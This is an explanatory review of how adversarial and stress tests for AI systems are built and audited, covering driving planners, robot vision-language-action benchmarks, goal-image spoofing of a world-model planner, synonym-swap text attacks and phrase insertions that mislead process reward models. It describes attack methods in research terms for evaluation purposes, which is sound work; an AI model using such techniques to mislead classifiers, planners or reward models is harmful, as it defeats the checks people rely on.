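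A scene can have a solution that the tested planner can't be adjusted to use. The rule-based planner couldn't change lanes, and in many head-on and rear-end scenes it crashed under every setting the researchers tried. Because they had already found solutions to these scenes, they could attribute the crashes to the planner's inability to change lanes. Adjusting the planner's settings on both ordinary and altered scenes reduced its collision rate from 68.6% to 51.4% in altered scenes but raised it from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones.

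Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a rule-based expert driver instead of a search. They call a scene solvable if at least one policy earns a return above a safety threshold, which is the same condition as λ-feasibility. The expert helps them build a set of preferred and less preferred scenes, and they adjust the scene generator to produce more preferred ones. They argue that unsolvable scenes harm training because every action brings a similar penalty, so the policy can't learn which action is better and may become too cautious.

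The method reached its results with up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline. It also chose scenes to match the policy's current ability, so the saving can't be attributed to solvability alone. The formal definition guarantees that a solution exists, but adjusting the generator only makes solvable scenes more likely.

As with *ManipScope*'s scripted expert, a failure by the reference driver doesn't prove that the task is impossible. A rule-based expert that never swerves will fail in scenes where swerving is the only escape, and these may be the scenes a learning policy most needs. STRIVE's search can similarly get stuck before it reaches an unusual path. A designer who discards every scene the reference driver can't solve will therefore discard some fair tests.

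### What could the driver have known?

STRIVE's search uses the other cars' movements for the next six seconds, which the tested planner can't see. In the cut-in scene, the search could find a solution in which the tested car starts braking 0.4 seconds before the slower car enters the lane, leaving a sufficient gap of 9 metres. Whether the planner should have done the same depends on what it could observe at that moment. An alert driver could have braked if the slower car had already drifted towards the line as cars normally do before a lane change, but if the drift looked like ordinary weaving, the solution depends on information the planner didn't have.

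A policy can also avoid this crash without predicting it. If the tested car were driving at 17 m/s, the gap would shrink by only 4.1 metres while it braked, so it could avoid hitting a car that cut in 5 metres ahead at any time. The scene is solvable if the test starts early enough for the tested car to slow to that speed, but not if it starts when the slower car crosses the line. An evaluator has to state when the test starts and decide whether driving at 17 m/s beside every slow lane is reasonable or overcautious.

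The λ-feasible set has the same problem, because each best response suits one environment that the agent can't identify in advance. Suppose Lanier and colleagues had put their agent in the middle of a corridor, with a hidden goal ten steps away at either end. A best response walks straight to the goal for a return of −9, so both environments are feasible at λ = −10. But an agent that doesn't know which end has the goal would need 30 steps to be sure of visiting both, and the episode lasts only 20, so no single policy is sure to solve both environments. The same was true of the two starting points on the track.

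A fairer reference driver would have the same sensors and reaction time as the tested driver and no knowledge of the future. DiffusionPlanner comes closer to this than STRIVE's search because it reacts to the scene as it unfolds, so its success is better evidence that the tested driver could have known what to do. But if STRIVE's search finds no safe path, that is better evidence that none existed, because the search had more information.

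### When the attack removes every solution

Some attacks aim to make the task impossible. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) place small obstacles around a robot arm that has to reach a target area. The attack succeeds if no collision-free path remains from the arm's starting position to any acceptable final position. The attacker may add only a few obstacles of limited size, and must keep them away from the start and the target so that the blockage isn't trivial. The attacker can't query the arm's planning software, so the method samples 15,000 possible arm positions, finds the parts of the space the arm occupies most often, and puts obstacles there.

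When an attack of this kind succeeds, even a perfect planner fails, so the result can't show that one planner is weaker than another. A planner that reports that no path exists is right, even if the score counts only completed movements. By Tang and colleagues' own definition, a successful attack measures how easily someone can make the task impossible, although they present it as a way to measure the robustness of planning algorithms. The result is still useful, for example when deciding where to put a robot arm and what people may leave near it.

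Their experiments record whether a planner finds a path in a single five-second attempt, which is slightly different from whether a path exists. In one scene, a single 5-centimetre box reduced the success rate of PRM\*, a common planner that tries random arm positions, to 71.2% over 500 runs. A randomly placed box left the rate close to 100%. If the box was in the same place in every run, a path still existed, since the planner found one in most of them. The failures then came from the planner and its time limit, so this attack made the task harder but not impossible.

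A success rate of zero would be harder to interpret. Planners of this kind can find a path but can't prove that none exists, so the planner could fail all 500 times because the obstacles block every route or because five seconds is too short to find a narrow gap. To show that the task is impossible, an evaluator would need a geometric proof that the obstacles separate the start from the target.

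## What must stay fixed when a robot's scene or instructions change?

A robot may misread the scene or the command even when the task is easy to complete. Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm and gripper movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on internet images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work.

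The arm's correct action depends mainly on which object the instruction refers to, where that object and its destination are, and what result the person wants. As with the red cup, a test that expects the robot to finish the task must preserve the target's identity, but it can change the target's appearance unless the instruction mentions it. If the instruction is to put the tomato soup in the basket, an attacker may recolour the tin or swap it for another brand of tomato soup, but may not replace it with ketchup.

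An attacker may move the target object, such as the cup on the shelf, anywhere the arm can reach. But some instructions identify the target by its position. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, includes instructions to pick up the bowl "next to the plate" or the one "between the plate and the ramekin". If an attacker moves such a bowl far enough, the instruction will describe a different bowl, or none.

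The goal must stay the same if the attacker claims only to have reworded the instruction. If the new instruction changes the goal, the evaluator has to change the success predicate to match.

### Robots that repeat an old movement

Models often score over 90% on LIBERO's 40 tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test reuses the training tasks and moves the objects too slightly for a person to notice. A robot could therefore do well by memorising one movement for each task.

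Zhou and colleagues altered a task in which a robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot fetched the dressing as usual. All three results resemble invariance-based errors, because what the robot should do changed but its behaviour did not.

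When the instruction is random letters, the ordinary success predicate can't detect the error. It checks only whether the dressing is in the basket, so a robot that ignores its instructions passes and one that waits for a readable instruction fails.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with blank instructions. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, though on long tasks it did much worse without one. A blank instruction has no definite right answer, and fetching the usual object may be a reasonable guess. The researchers therefore also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. This is better evidence of a fault, because the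 request was clear and the requested object was in front of the robot.

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 25.3 percentage points, less than any other kind of change in the study except new backgrounds. But rewording can't affect a model that ignores the wording, so a small drop doesn't show that the model understands language.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two models failed completely once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and a stronger model, π0.5, failed beyond about 0.4. The arm tended to reach for the old location. Fei and colleagues found that adding other objects around the target lowered several models' performance only a little, while moving the target lowered it a lot.

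Both groups conclude that the models rely on memorised positions or movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a later benchmark by several of the researchers behind *LIBERO-PRO*, describes the same failures but cautions that they don't establish memorisation as the cause. A test by Fei and colleagues supports this caution: success fell to nearly zero when they replaced every camera image with a black frame, although a robot replaying a stored movement could still have found the objects in their usual places. The models evidently use their cameras for something, but a black frame is so unlike the training images that it might also disrupt a memorised movement.

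*LIBERO-PRO* reports a collapse to 0.0% as its headline result, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks after the objects moved. The paper's definition of a changed task also replaces the success predicate but keeps the old instruction. Read literally, the robot would be asked for the dressing and penalized for not fetching the soup, which no policy could know to do. This is probably a notation error.

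### A condition for each kind of change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines 42 kinds of change, of which 22 are static (set before the robot starts) and 20 are runtime (happening while it works). The goal and success predicate always stay the same, and the robot must still be able to reach the objects and complete the task. Each kind of change also has its own condition, as in these examples.

| Change | What the designer may alter | What must hold |
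|---|---|---|
| Moved target | Its place on the table and the direction it faces | It is the same object, with the same goal |
| Replaced target | The particular object, which may be new to the robot | It belongs to the same class and the gripper can hold it |
| Similar objects | Neighbours that share the target's class, colour or shape | The intended target stays the same |
| Obstacle at the start | Objects that restrict the approach or the route | The arm can take up the positions it needs, and a complete collision-free route exists |
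| Obstacle during the run | An object on the route ahead | Another collision-free route exists |
| Dropped object | Where the object ends up | The place is reachable and free of collisions |
| Camera shift | The position or angle of a camera | The shift stays constant during the run |
| Reworded instruction | The wording | The goal, the objects and the order of actions stay the same |

Some of these conditions keep the task feasible by avoiding realistic physics. For a dropped object, the program places the object somewhere the arm can recover it instead of simulating a fall, which might send it under a cabinet.

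The condition for similar objects can hold even when the instruction no longer identifies the designer's intended target. One illustrated case adds a yellow moka pot to the scene, and one of LIBERO's tasks is to put "both moka pots" on the stove. If the extra pot appeared in that task, the robot would have to guess which two the person meant. The condition for camera shifts concerns only how long the shift lasts. It doesn't require the target to stay in view, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot has enough information.

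The designers relied on human review to catch such problems. They applied the 42 changes to LIBERO's 40 tasks and kept 1,648 valid combinations, 335 of them on the eight tasks reserved for testing. In each of six review rounds, they ran π0.5 twice on every combination, producing 19,776 runs and more than 82 hours of video in total. They looked for impossible positions, blocked routes and changes that happened at the wrong moment, and corrected or removed the faulty cases.

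Evaluators can spot a bowl floating above the table in a video, but they can't tell from watching π0.5 fail whether a better policy would have succeeded. The test results provide some evidence of this. In one group of tasks with an obstacle on the route, 16 of the 17 tested policies succeeded in at most 10% of runs, while the other, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 98.3%. Without LingBot-VA's result, an evaluator might well have suspected that the obstacle had blocked every route. Training π0.5 on a small set of altered tasks also raised its success rate on the test tasks with obstacles from 19.8% to 96.3%.

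### How much the robots lost

Without changes, the 17 policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs on the test tasks. Static changes lowered success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points (about 32 on average), and runtime changes lowered them by 16.7 to 32.5 points (26.5 on average). A good score in ordinary runs didn't guarantee a good score after a change. The policy FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 in ordinary runs (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often under runtime changes (70.1% versus 73.8%).

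Measuring losses in percentage points can make a weak policy look more robust than it is. π0 had the smallest static loss, 25.1 points, but it started at only 63.8% and so kept about three-fifths of its successes. MolmoAct2 lost 26.0 points from 97.2% and kept nearly three-quarters. The averages also depend on which changes the designers included, since a reworded instruction counts as much as a moved target.

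These are stress tests. Their designers chose the size and direction of each change for each task and mostly didn't optimise the changes against a particular policy, so the scores don't measure how well the policies would resist an attack.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a test in which the robot responds to a runtime change by replaying the actions from a run where nothing changed. The researchers present replay as a way of recovering from a disturbance, but it is also useful for checking which changes leave the old movement correct. The table compares replay with letting four policies continue as normal. The replay column gives the range across the same four policies.

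| Runtime change | Replay of old actions | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 0–2% | 50.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Destination moved | 2–8% | 76.9% | 38.2% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| Obstacle on the route | 9–17% | 21.1% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 9.0% |
| Camera moved | 91–99% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 16.6% | 75.8% |
| Lighting changed | 91–99% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
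| Instruction reworded | 91–100% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The table leaves out OpenVLA-OFT, for which replay worked only about half the time even after a change of lighting.

When the camera moves, the old actions still succeed in over 90% of runs, but three of the four policies succeed in less than 17%. Those policies are too sensitive, because they change a movement that was already right. When the target moves, the old actions almost never work, so the policy has to respond. Most of the policies fail here too, but an evaluator would have to look at where the arm went, not just at the scores, to tell whether it went to the old place or aimed for the new one and missed.

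Two tests with the same name can also require different things of a robot. Fei and colleagues found that after a camera change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without one. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the order reversed under a static camera shift on the long tasks, where the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 0.0% of runs and the version without one in 73.3%. This may be because Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that watches the whole scene, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lets the designer shift other cameras or change their alignment with one another.

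Combined changes need a fresh check for feasibility. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs when the designers altered an object and the opening it had to fit through, and in 87% to 99% when they altered only an object's colour. With both changes at once, all five fell to between 9% and 13%. The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. But one of the eight test tasks is 12.5% of the total, so the scores would look much the same if the combination had made the other seven impossible. The review rounds covered the 1,648 single changes. A new colour shouldn't stop an object from fitting through an opening, so an evaluator should first rule out an error in how the program combined the two changes.

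### Training a robot to tell the changes apart

The replay results suggest that a robot needs to learn when to keep its movement and when to change it. Varying the training scenes at random doesn't provide this information. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add it during reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for completing the task.

For each camera image o, their program makes two altered versions. The task-preserving version o⁺ removes distracting objects and changes the background. The task-altering version o⁻ moves or turns the target. If π is the policy and ℓ the instruction, training minimises

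L = L_task + w₁ KL(π(·|o, ℓ) ‖ π(·|o⁺, ℓ)) − w₂ min(c, KL(π(·|o, ℓ) ‖ π(·|o⁻, ℓ))).

L_task is the usual reinforcement learning loss, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of action probabilities, and w₁ and w₂ are positive weights. The middle term penalises the policy for acting differently when only the background has changed. The last term rewards it for acting differently when the target has moved, up to a cap c that stops the difference from growing without limit.

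Peng and colleagues tested the method in a simulator where an arm has to put an object on a plate. The average success rate across four kinds of unfamiliar scene rose from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA and from 46.3% to 62.9% for π0.5. They also tested the two extra terms separately with π0.5.

| Training | New table texture | New lighting | New target pose | More clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% |
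| With the invariance term | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| With the sensitivity term | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% |
| With both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% |

On its own, the sensitivity term lowered success with moved targets, the one change it was meant to help with, probably because it rewards any different action, even a wrong one. If the cup moves to the right, an arm that swings to the left also gets the bonus, and only the task reward can train it to move in the correct direction. The bonus also doesn't depend on how far the target moved, although a shift of a millimetre should hardly affect the action.

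Adding both terms to the task reward raised success on moved targets by 12.9 points, but adding the invariance term alone raised it by 11.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy benefits from learning which changes to ignore, and weaker evidence that this training teaches it which changes to react to.

The method also requires someone to specify φ. The simulator marks the pixels that belong to the robot, the target and the plate, and the program treats everything else as background. If another object is between the arm and the target, it disappears from the task-preserving version, and the invariance term encourages the arm to move as if the object weren't there. The task reward counteracts this only when a collision makes the robot fail. Outside a simulator, the developers would also need another network to find the relevant pixels, and wherever that network made mistakes,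 the method would be wrong about what to ignore.

### Changing a goal that comes as a picture

Some robots receive their goal as an image of the desired result. LeWorldModel, a network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts, turns each image into a list of 192 numbers. A planner then tries out sequences of actions in the model and prefers those that minimise

C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

where ẑ is the predicted list for the final scene and z_g is the list for the goal image. The planner never sees the goal in any other form, so whoever controls z_g controls what it tries to do.

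Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked this step in Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. They changed each pixel of the goal image by at most 4/255, which a person would hardly notice. This brought the image's list of numbers close to the list for a scene with the block 17 pixels away, about twice the error the task allows. The camera images during the run stayed accurate.

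Over 300 episodes, the attack reduced the success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%, and to 21.3% with a larger budget of 8/255. With random noise of up to 8/255, the success rate was 87.7%. At the larger budget, the block ended up nearer the false position than the true one in 65% of episodes, so the attack usually redirected the planner rather than merely disrupting it.

The intended goal stays the same under this attack, because a person still sees the original position in the altered picture. The researchers also gave the planner an ordinary image of the block in the false position, and its success rate was 18.3%. That image shows a different goal, so a planner that reaches it has followed its instructions and fails only because the evaluator still checks the old position. The 18.3% is therefore a benchmark for how low the score falls when the planner fully accepts the false goal, not its error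 rate.

The effect was smaller on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and a budget of 8/255 reduced success from 70.0% to 53.2%. Bhosikar and colleagues found that the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start of 73.2% of Cube episodes, compared with less than 9% in each of the other three environments they tested. They separated these episodes from the rest.

| Cube episodes | Number | Success before | Success under attack |
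|---|---|---|---|
| Goal already met at the start | 183 | 81.4% | 62.3% |
| Goal not yet met | 67 | 38.8% | 28.4% |

Converting these percentages into episodes shows that the attack reduced the number of successes by 42, and in 35 of those episodes the cube had started in the right place. Most of the measured damage thus came from the planner disturbing a task that was already complete. The remaining episodes account for only seven lost successes, too few for a firm conclusion. A robot that did nothing would presumably have met the goal in 73.2% of episodes, slightly more than the planner managed without an attack. An evaluator measuring whether an attack prevents a robot from reaching its goal should leave out episodes that start at the goal, or at least report them separately, as this study does.

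Unintended differences between comparison images can also distort the results. In another environment, Reacher, the researchers redrew a goal scene without moving the robot's arm, but their program drew the checkered floor in a slightly different place. This alone reduced success from 56% to between 27% and 30%, so an evaluator could wrongly blame a false arm position for failures caused by the floor. For the reported tests, the researchers instead took the false goal from a real frame with the arm in another position. All of these attacks required full access to the image encoder and changed digital images, so they don't establish that a printed photograph could have the same effect.

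### When variation is part of the job

In all the robot tests so far, the designers start from a normal task and measure how much a change reduces performance. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single normal scene in *VABAR*, a benchmark inspired by industrial and medical work. Their robots sort and hang tools, assemble gears, pack syringes, plug in cables and route them around pegs. Factory parts are expected to arrive in different positions, so a change in position is part of the job rather than a disturbance.

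The designers still need to define which scenes are allowed. Task invariance requires every scene to present the same task. Physical feasibility requires that objects are supported, don't overlap and fit together geometrically. A separate condition requires everything to be within the robot's reach. The designers also aim to make every scene solvable with the same basic skills, such as grasping and aligning, or extensions of them.

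Task invariance in *VABAR* is looser than the conditions in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, because the end result can differ between scenes as long as the kind of job stays the same. For example, the easier gear task has two gears and the harder one three, and a cable may have to pass around a different sequence of pegs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps each task's success condition the same, which makes it easier to compare a robot's scores before and after a change.

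*VABAR* applies its physical feasibility condition to the starting scene, but a robot may have no way to finish the task even from a sensible start. For the gears, the designers can avoid part of this problem by starting from a correct assembly and removing some of the gears. This proves that the gears fit together, but not that the arm can put them back. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is stricter when it adds an obstacle, because it requires a complete collision-free route.

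Xie and colleagues also wrote a reference program for each job, which uses the same perception, planning and control software as the AI agents they tested. The gear program completed 100% of the easier scenes and 90% of the harder ones, so nearly all of them are solvable. The cable program succeeded in 86.7% of the easier scenes but only 30.0% of the harder ones, where the port's position varies. When a reference program fails, the scene may still be solvable.

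Even a program that succeeds in one version of the benchmark may fail in another. Xie and colleagues built every task in two simulators that differ in textures, lighting and details of the robot. On the harder cable-routing scenes, the same program succeeded in 46.7% of runs in one simulator and 5.0% in the other.

*VABAR* treats variation as normal, so the fall from 86.7% to 30.0% reflects the difference between two levels of difficulty, both within the range the robot is supposed to handle, and not the effect of an attack. An attack designer can still use the conditions to decide which changes are fair. For example, an attacker could turn the port to whichever permitted angle the robot handles worst, and every resulting scene could also occur on an ordinary working day.

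## How can an evaluator separate adversarial influence from legitimate change?

Designers can state sensible constraints and still produce attacks that break them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) examined two leading attacks on text classifiers, both of which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The new texts often had a different meaning, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the attacks' similarity limits to match what people accepted, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Part of that drop came from excluding texts whose meaning had changed. But tighter limits also leave an attack fewer legitimate words to try, so the drop doesn't measure how many of the original successes were false.

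Evaluators use matched controls and validity audits to separate adversarial influence from legitimate change. A matched control is a second altered case that differs from the attack only in the feature under study. In a validity audit, people or programs check whether attacked cases met the stated constraints.

### Rewording an instruction or changing it

Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, give a robot three versions of an instruction in the same scene. The original might be "put the milk in the basket". The control rewords it without changing the task, for example "place the milk into the basket". The third version, which they call the break, asks for the orange juice instead. In the terms used here, φ has to return the same value for the original and the control, and a different value for the break.

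If the robot does worse after a rewording that keeps the same meaning, it is too sensitive to the words. If it still fetches the milk when the person asks for orange juice, it is too invariant. The rewording also serves as a control for the changed request, because a robot that changes its movement after any rewording could appear to have understood the new request.

The researchers tested the policy π0.5 alone and with several additions. Their own addition adjusts the policy's actions according to the instruction. Another, HAMLET, lets the policy use its history. Each figure in the table is based on 200 simulated runs.

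| Policy | Milk delivered, original instruction | Milk delivered, reworded instruction | Milk delivered after a request for juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| π0.5 with action adjustment | 98.0% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 with HAMLET | 44.0% | 43.0% | 0.0% |

Lower figures in the last column are better, but a robot that never moved would also score zero. HAMLET's zero means little because that version delivered the milk in fewer than half of the ordinary runs. The researchers therefore also recorded whether the robot completed the new task, the old one or neither. Over 800 runs with four pairs of objects, π0.5 alone completed the new task in 2.3% of runs and the old one in 89.0%. With the adjustment, it completed the new task in 68.5% of runs, the old one in none and neither in 31.5%. The adjustment stopped the robot from fetching the wrong object, but about a quarter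 of those errors were replaced by runs in which it completed neither task.

Another control tested whether any disturbance would have stopped the robot from repeating the old task. With random adjustments of the same size, the robot completed the new task in only 1.5% of runs and the old one in 88.5%. The benefit therefore depended on how the adjustment changed the actions, not just on its size. The benefit was much smaller when the person asked for cream cheese instead of butter. The robot then completed the new task in 26.5% of runs and still fetched the butter in 56.5%.

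A poorly chosen control can greatly change the apparent size of an effect. On a task with a bowl on a ramekin, another policy succeeded in 97.0% of ordinary runs but only 42.0% of runs in which the researchers had changed the visual style of the scene, a drop of 55 points. On the clean runs matched to the restyled ones, however, the policy succeeded in only 54.0%, so the style accounts for a drop of 12 points. When the researchers added a correction for visual changes, success in the restyled scenes rose to 70.0%, while success in the matched clean runs stayed at 54.0%. The policy now did better in the restyled scenes, so either the correction did more than undo the effect of the style or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

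### A dangerous scene or an unusual one

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei et al., 2026) keeps the instruction fixed and rearranges the objects so that the robot's usual action causes harm. Suppose a robot has to clear a book from a desk. In the safe scene, it can just lift the book. In the trap, a heavy object rests on the book and will fall if the robot lifts it. In the control, called a null trap, the same heavy object stands beside the book. The desk looks about as unusual as in the trap, but lifting the book is harmless.

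Each set of three scenes must pass three checks. The trap must stay stable for 30 simulated seconds without the robot. The usual action must cause the hazard in the trap and complete the task harmlessly in the other two scenes. Five volunteers must all find the layouts plausible. The next table gives the range of results for five robot policies and two world models (which predict how a scene will develop), and the pooled results of three policies on physical robots.

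| Systems tested | Safe scene completed | Hazard in the trap | Hazard in the null trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five policies, simulated | 81.4–95.7% | 78.6–92.9% | 0.0–1.4% |
| Two world models, simulated | 80.0–85.7% | 81.4–86.4% | 0.0–0.7% |
| Three policies, physical | 59.0% | 82.4% | 1.2% |

Hazards were rare in the null traps, so an unusual layout alone doesn't explain the harm. But the rate is low partly because the second check guarantees that the usual action is harmless in the null trap. A robot that repeats this action exactly will cause no hazards there. The control therefore rules out only the possibility that an unfamiliar desk makes the robot erratic enough to cause harm.

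The control also can't show that the robot had a safe way to finish the task in the trap. The researchers define an attack as a rearrangement that keeps the task feasible, but none of the three checks tests for a safe solution. They did check for one in two hazards they added later, involving a drawer and a door. With the book, the solution is obvious, because the robot can move the heavy object first. But in another category, the robot is told to put plastic into a hot pan, so any robot that obeys causes the hazard, and the right response is to refuse. As with the blue cup, the evaluator then has to reward a refusal, but the hazard rate doesn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a robot that never moves.

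To test whether a viewer could have recognised the danger, the researchers showed ten volunteers 30 of the scenes with their instructions and asked whether the proposed action was hazardous. The volunteers recognised 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe scenes, so the images evidently contained enough information. But the sample had 15 traps, 15 safe scenes and no null traps. The volunteers may have done well partly by treating any odd layout as dangerous, which null traps would have revealed.

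Matched scenes also let an evaluator count the pairs in which a robot completes the safe scene but causes a hazard in the trap. The policy OpenVLA did this in 62.9% of pairs, while in a separate experiment it caused a hazard in 80.0% of traps. The paired figure is better evidence that the new layout caused the harm, because it excludes tasks the robot couldn't do anyway. For the physical robots, the paired figure could be at most 59.0%, the rate at which they completed the safe scenes.

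The paired results also show how much the measurements vary. The world model Cosmos Policy completed 85.7% of safe scenes and caused a hazard in 81.4% of traps. If those rates had held in the paired experiment, both outcomes would have occurred in at least 67.1% of pairs, but the published figure is 55.7%. At least one of the two rates must therefore have been nearly 6 points lower in that experiment. Given that much variation, most differences between models in *EnvTrap* are too small to interpret.

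### What auditors ask

A matched control tests a whole type of change, while an audit looks at individual cases. An audit's result depends on what the judges have to decide.

The problem that Morris and colleagues found in text attacks persists. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extend an attack that replaces or deletes words. It succeeded in almost every case against a fact-checking model that had gone through adversarial training. BLEURT, a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, gave the altered texts an average score of 0.84 out of 1. But human judges in a 2024 competition found that only 7% of the texts they examined kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one altered text about the band Rage Against the Machine, "stopped being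 together" became "stopped being pants".

According to Fazla and colleagues, the meaning probably changes because the attack takes its new words from a network that predicts which words fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The automatic score is high because BLEURT, the program that grades the texts, also helps to choose them. When the attack finds several successful texts, it uses BLEURT to pick the final one.

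The 7% figure covers only texts from the fact-checking task, one of five in the study, and 96% of those texts targeted the same model. It also measures whether a text kept its meaning, not whether it kept its correct label. If an attack turns one false claim into another, the meaning changes but the correct label doesn't, and a classifier that now calls the claim true is still wrong. The share of texts that kept their correct label may therefore be well above 7%.

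In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) showed 346 people photographs altered by six attacks that recolour or partly regenerate an image, with no set limit on pixel changes. Each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs, without knowing which were which, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the researchers discarded the results of those who failed attention checks.

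Because an attack designer wants to show that people see no difference, the researchers use an equivalence test. An ordinary test may find no significant difference only because it had too few participants. The equivalence test requires evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked photographs differ by less than a chosen margin, here 0.2 points. No attack came close to meeting that margin, and the best one, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

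These ratings measure plausibility. Nobody asked the participants what the photographs showed, although the definition of an attack in *SCOOTER* requires people to give the same label as before. One attack, for example, adds red colouring to a photograph from the class "green lizard". A viewer who thinks the picture looks edited may still see a green lizard, or may reasonably choose another label. Asking what the images show would be especially useful for another attack, ACA, because its images only vaguely resemble the originals.

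*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on process reward models, which score the steps of a written solution and help developers train other models. The attacks add redundant steps to mathematical solutions, reorder steps or insert phrases such as "clearly". Three graduate researchers reviewed 500 altered solutions and answered two questions about each, without knowing the type of attack or the model's score.

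| Alteration | Same final answer | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Added steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The second question matters because these models are supposed to judge reasoning. If reordering makes a step rely on a later one, a lower score is justified even though the final answer is the same. For Math-Shepherd, one of these models, reordering reduced the correlation between score and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229, and reorderings that broke the reasoning could have caused part of that drop.

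Shihab and colleagues removed invalid cases and kept 4,687 of their 5,000 solutions. The review of 500 solutions can explain only a small part of the 313 removals. Even if all 500 had been reorderings, which had an invalid rate of 11.3%, only about 57 would have been invalid. Most of the removals must have had another cause, such as answers that a program couldn't read, so some invalid solutions probably remain among those that nobody reviewed.

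When the model has to act, an evaluator should separately check that the task can still be solved. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate Android phones. Its benchmark, AnTrap, interrupts 236 tasks with ten kinds of problem, such as pop-ups, misplaced taps and frozen screens. Annotators check whether each task was originally solvable, whether it is still solvable after the interruption, and whether the interruption could happen on a real phone. In the validated sample, 91% of tasks passed all three checks, and the researchers revised the rest.

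The 91% figure combines faults with different consequences. An unsolvable original task is a mistake in the benchmark, while making a solvable task unsolvable is a fault in the attack. An implausible interruption may still reveal a real weakness in the agent.

Gan and colleagues also had a person attempt the tasks, which gives more direct evidence than a judgement. The person completed 94.1% of the original tasks and between 92.4% and 94.1% under six of the ten kinds of interruption. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 74.2% to an average of 66.5% across all ten. The six kinds therefore left most tasks solvable, and most of the model's loss under them reflects its difficulty recovering. The study gives no human result for the other four kinds, which include hallucinated screen elements and repeated loops. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. For example, one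 model completed five more tasks, a gain of 2.1 points, when the attack obscured part of the screen.

### Who judges, and which cases

Reviewers who know that a model failed may look harder for a reason to excuse or blame it. The reviewers in *EST-PRM* avoided this problem because they didn't see the model's scores. The reviewers in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* watched videos of a policy attempting the tasks, so they could see when it failed.

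Researchers usually report agreement between judges with a statistic that corrects for chance, because two judges who each call 95% of cases valid at random would still agree 90.5% of the time. Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. The three reviewers in *EST-PRM* reached 0.82. A high value shows that the judges applied the same standard, which may still be wrong.

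The audits also covered different sets of cases. In AnTrap, annotators checked the tasks before they were included. Shihab and colleagues sampled from altered solutions regardless of the model's score. In *SCOOTER*, every attacked photograph had already fooled the classifier. Selecting only successful attacks is sensible for learning how they look, but it causes problems when an evaluator uses the result to correct a failure rate.

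### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose that an attack alters 1,000 cases and the model fails 600 of them. An audit of all 1,000 finds 150 cases in which the right answer changed and 90 that no policy could complete. All 240 are among the failures. The raw attack success rate is 600/1,000, or 60%. The rate among valid cases is

(600 − 240) / (1,000 − 240) = 360/760 = 47.4%.

The evaluator has to subtract the invalid cases from the total as well as the failures. Dividing 360 by 1,000 gives 36%, but this counts the 240 invalid cases as passes.

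A perfect model would still have a raw failure rate of 24% on this test because it would fail all 240 invalid cases. In 150 of them, it would give the new correct answer, which the evaluator would mark as wrong, and it couldn't complete the other 90. Invalid cases can also make the difference between models look smaller. If a second model fails the same 240 invalid cases and 180 valid ones, its raw failure rate is 42%, which is 70% of the first model's. Its rate on valid cases is 23.7%, half of the first model's.

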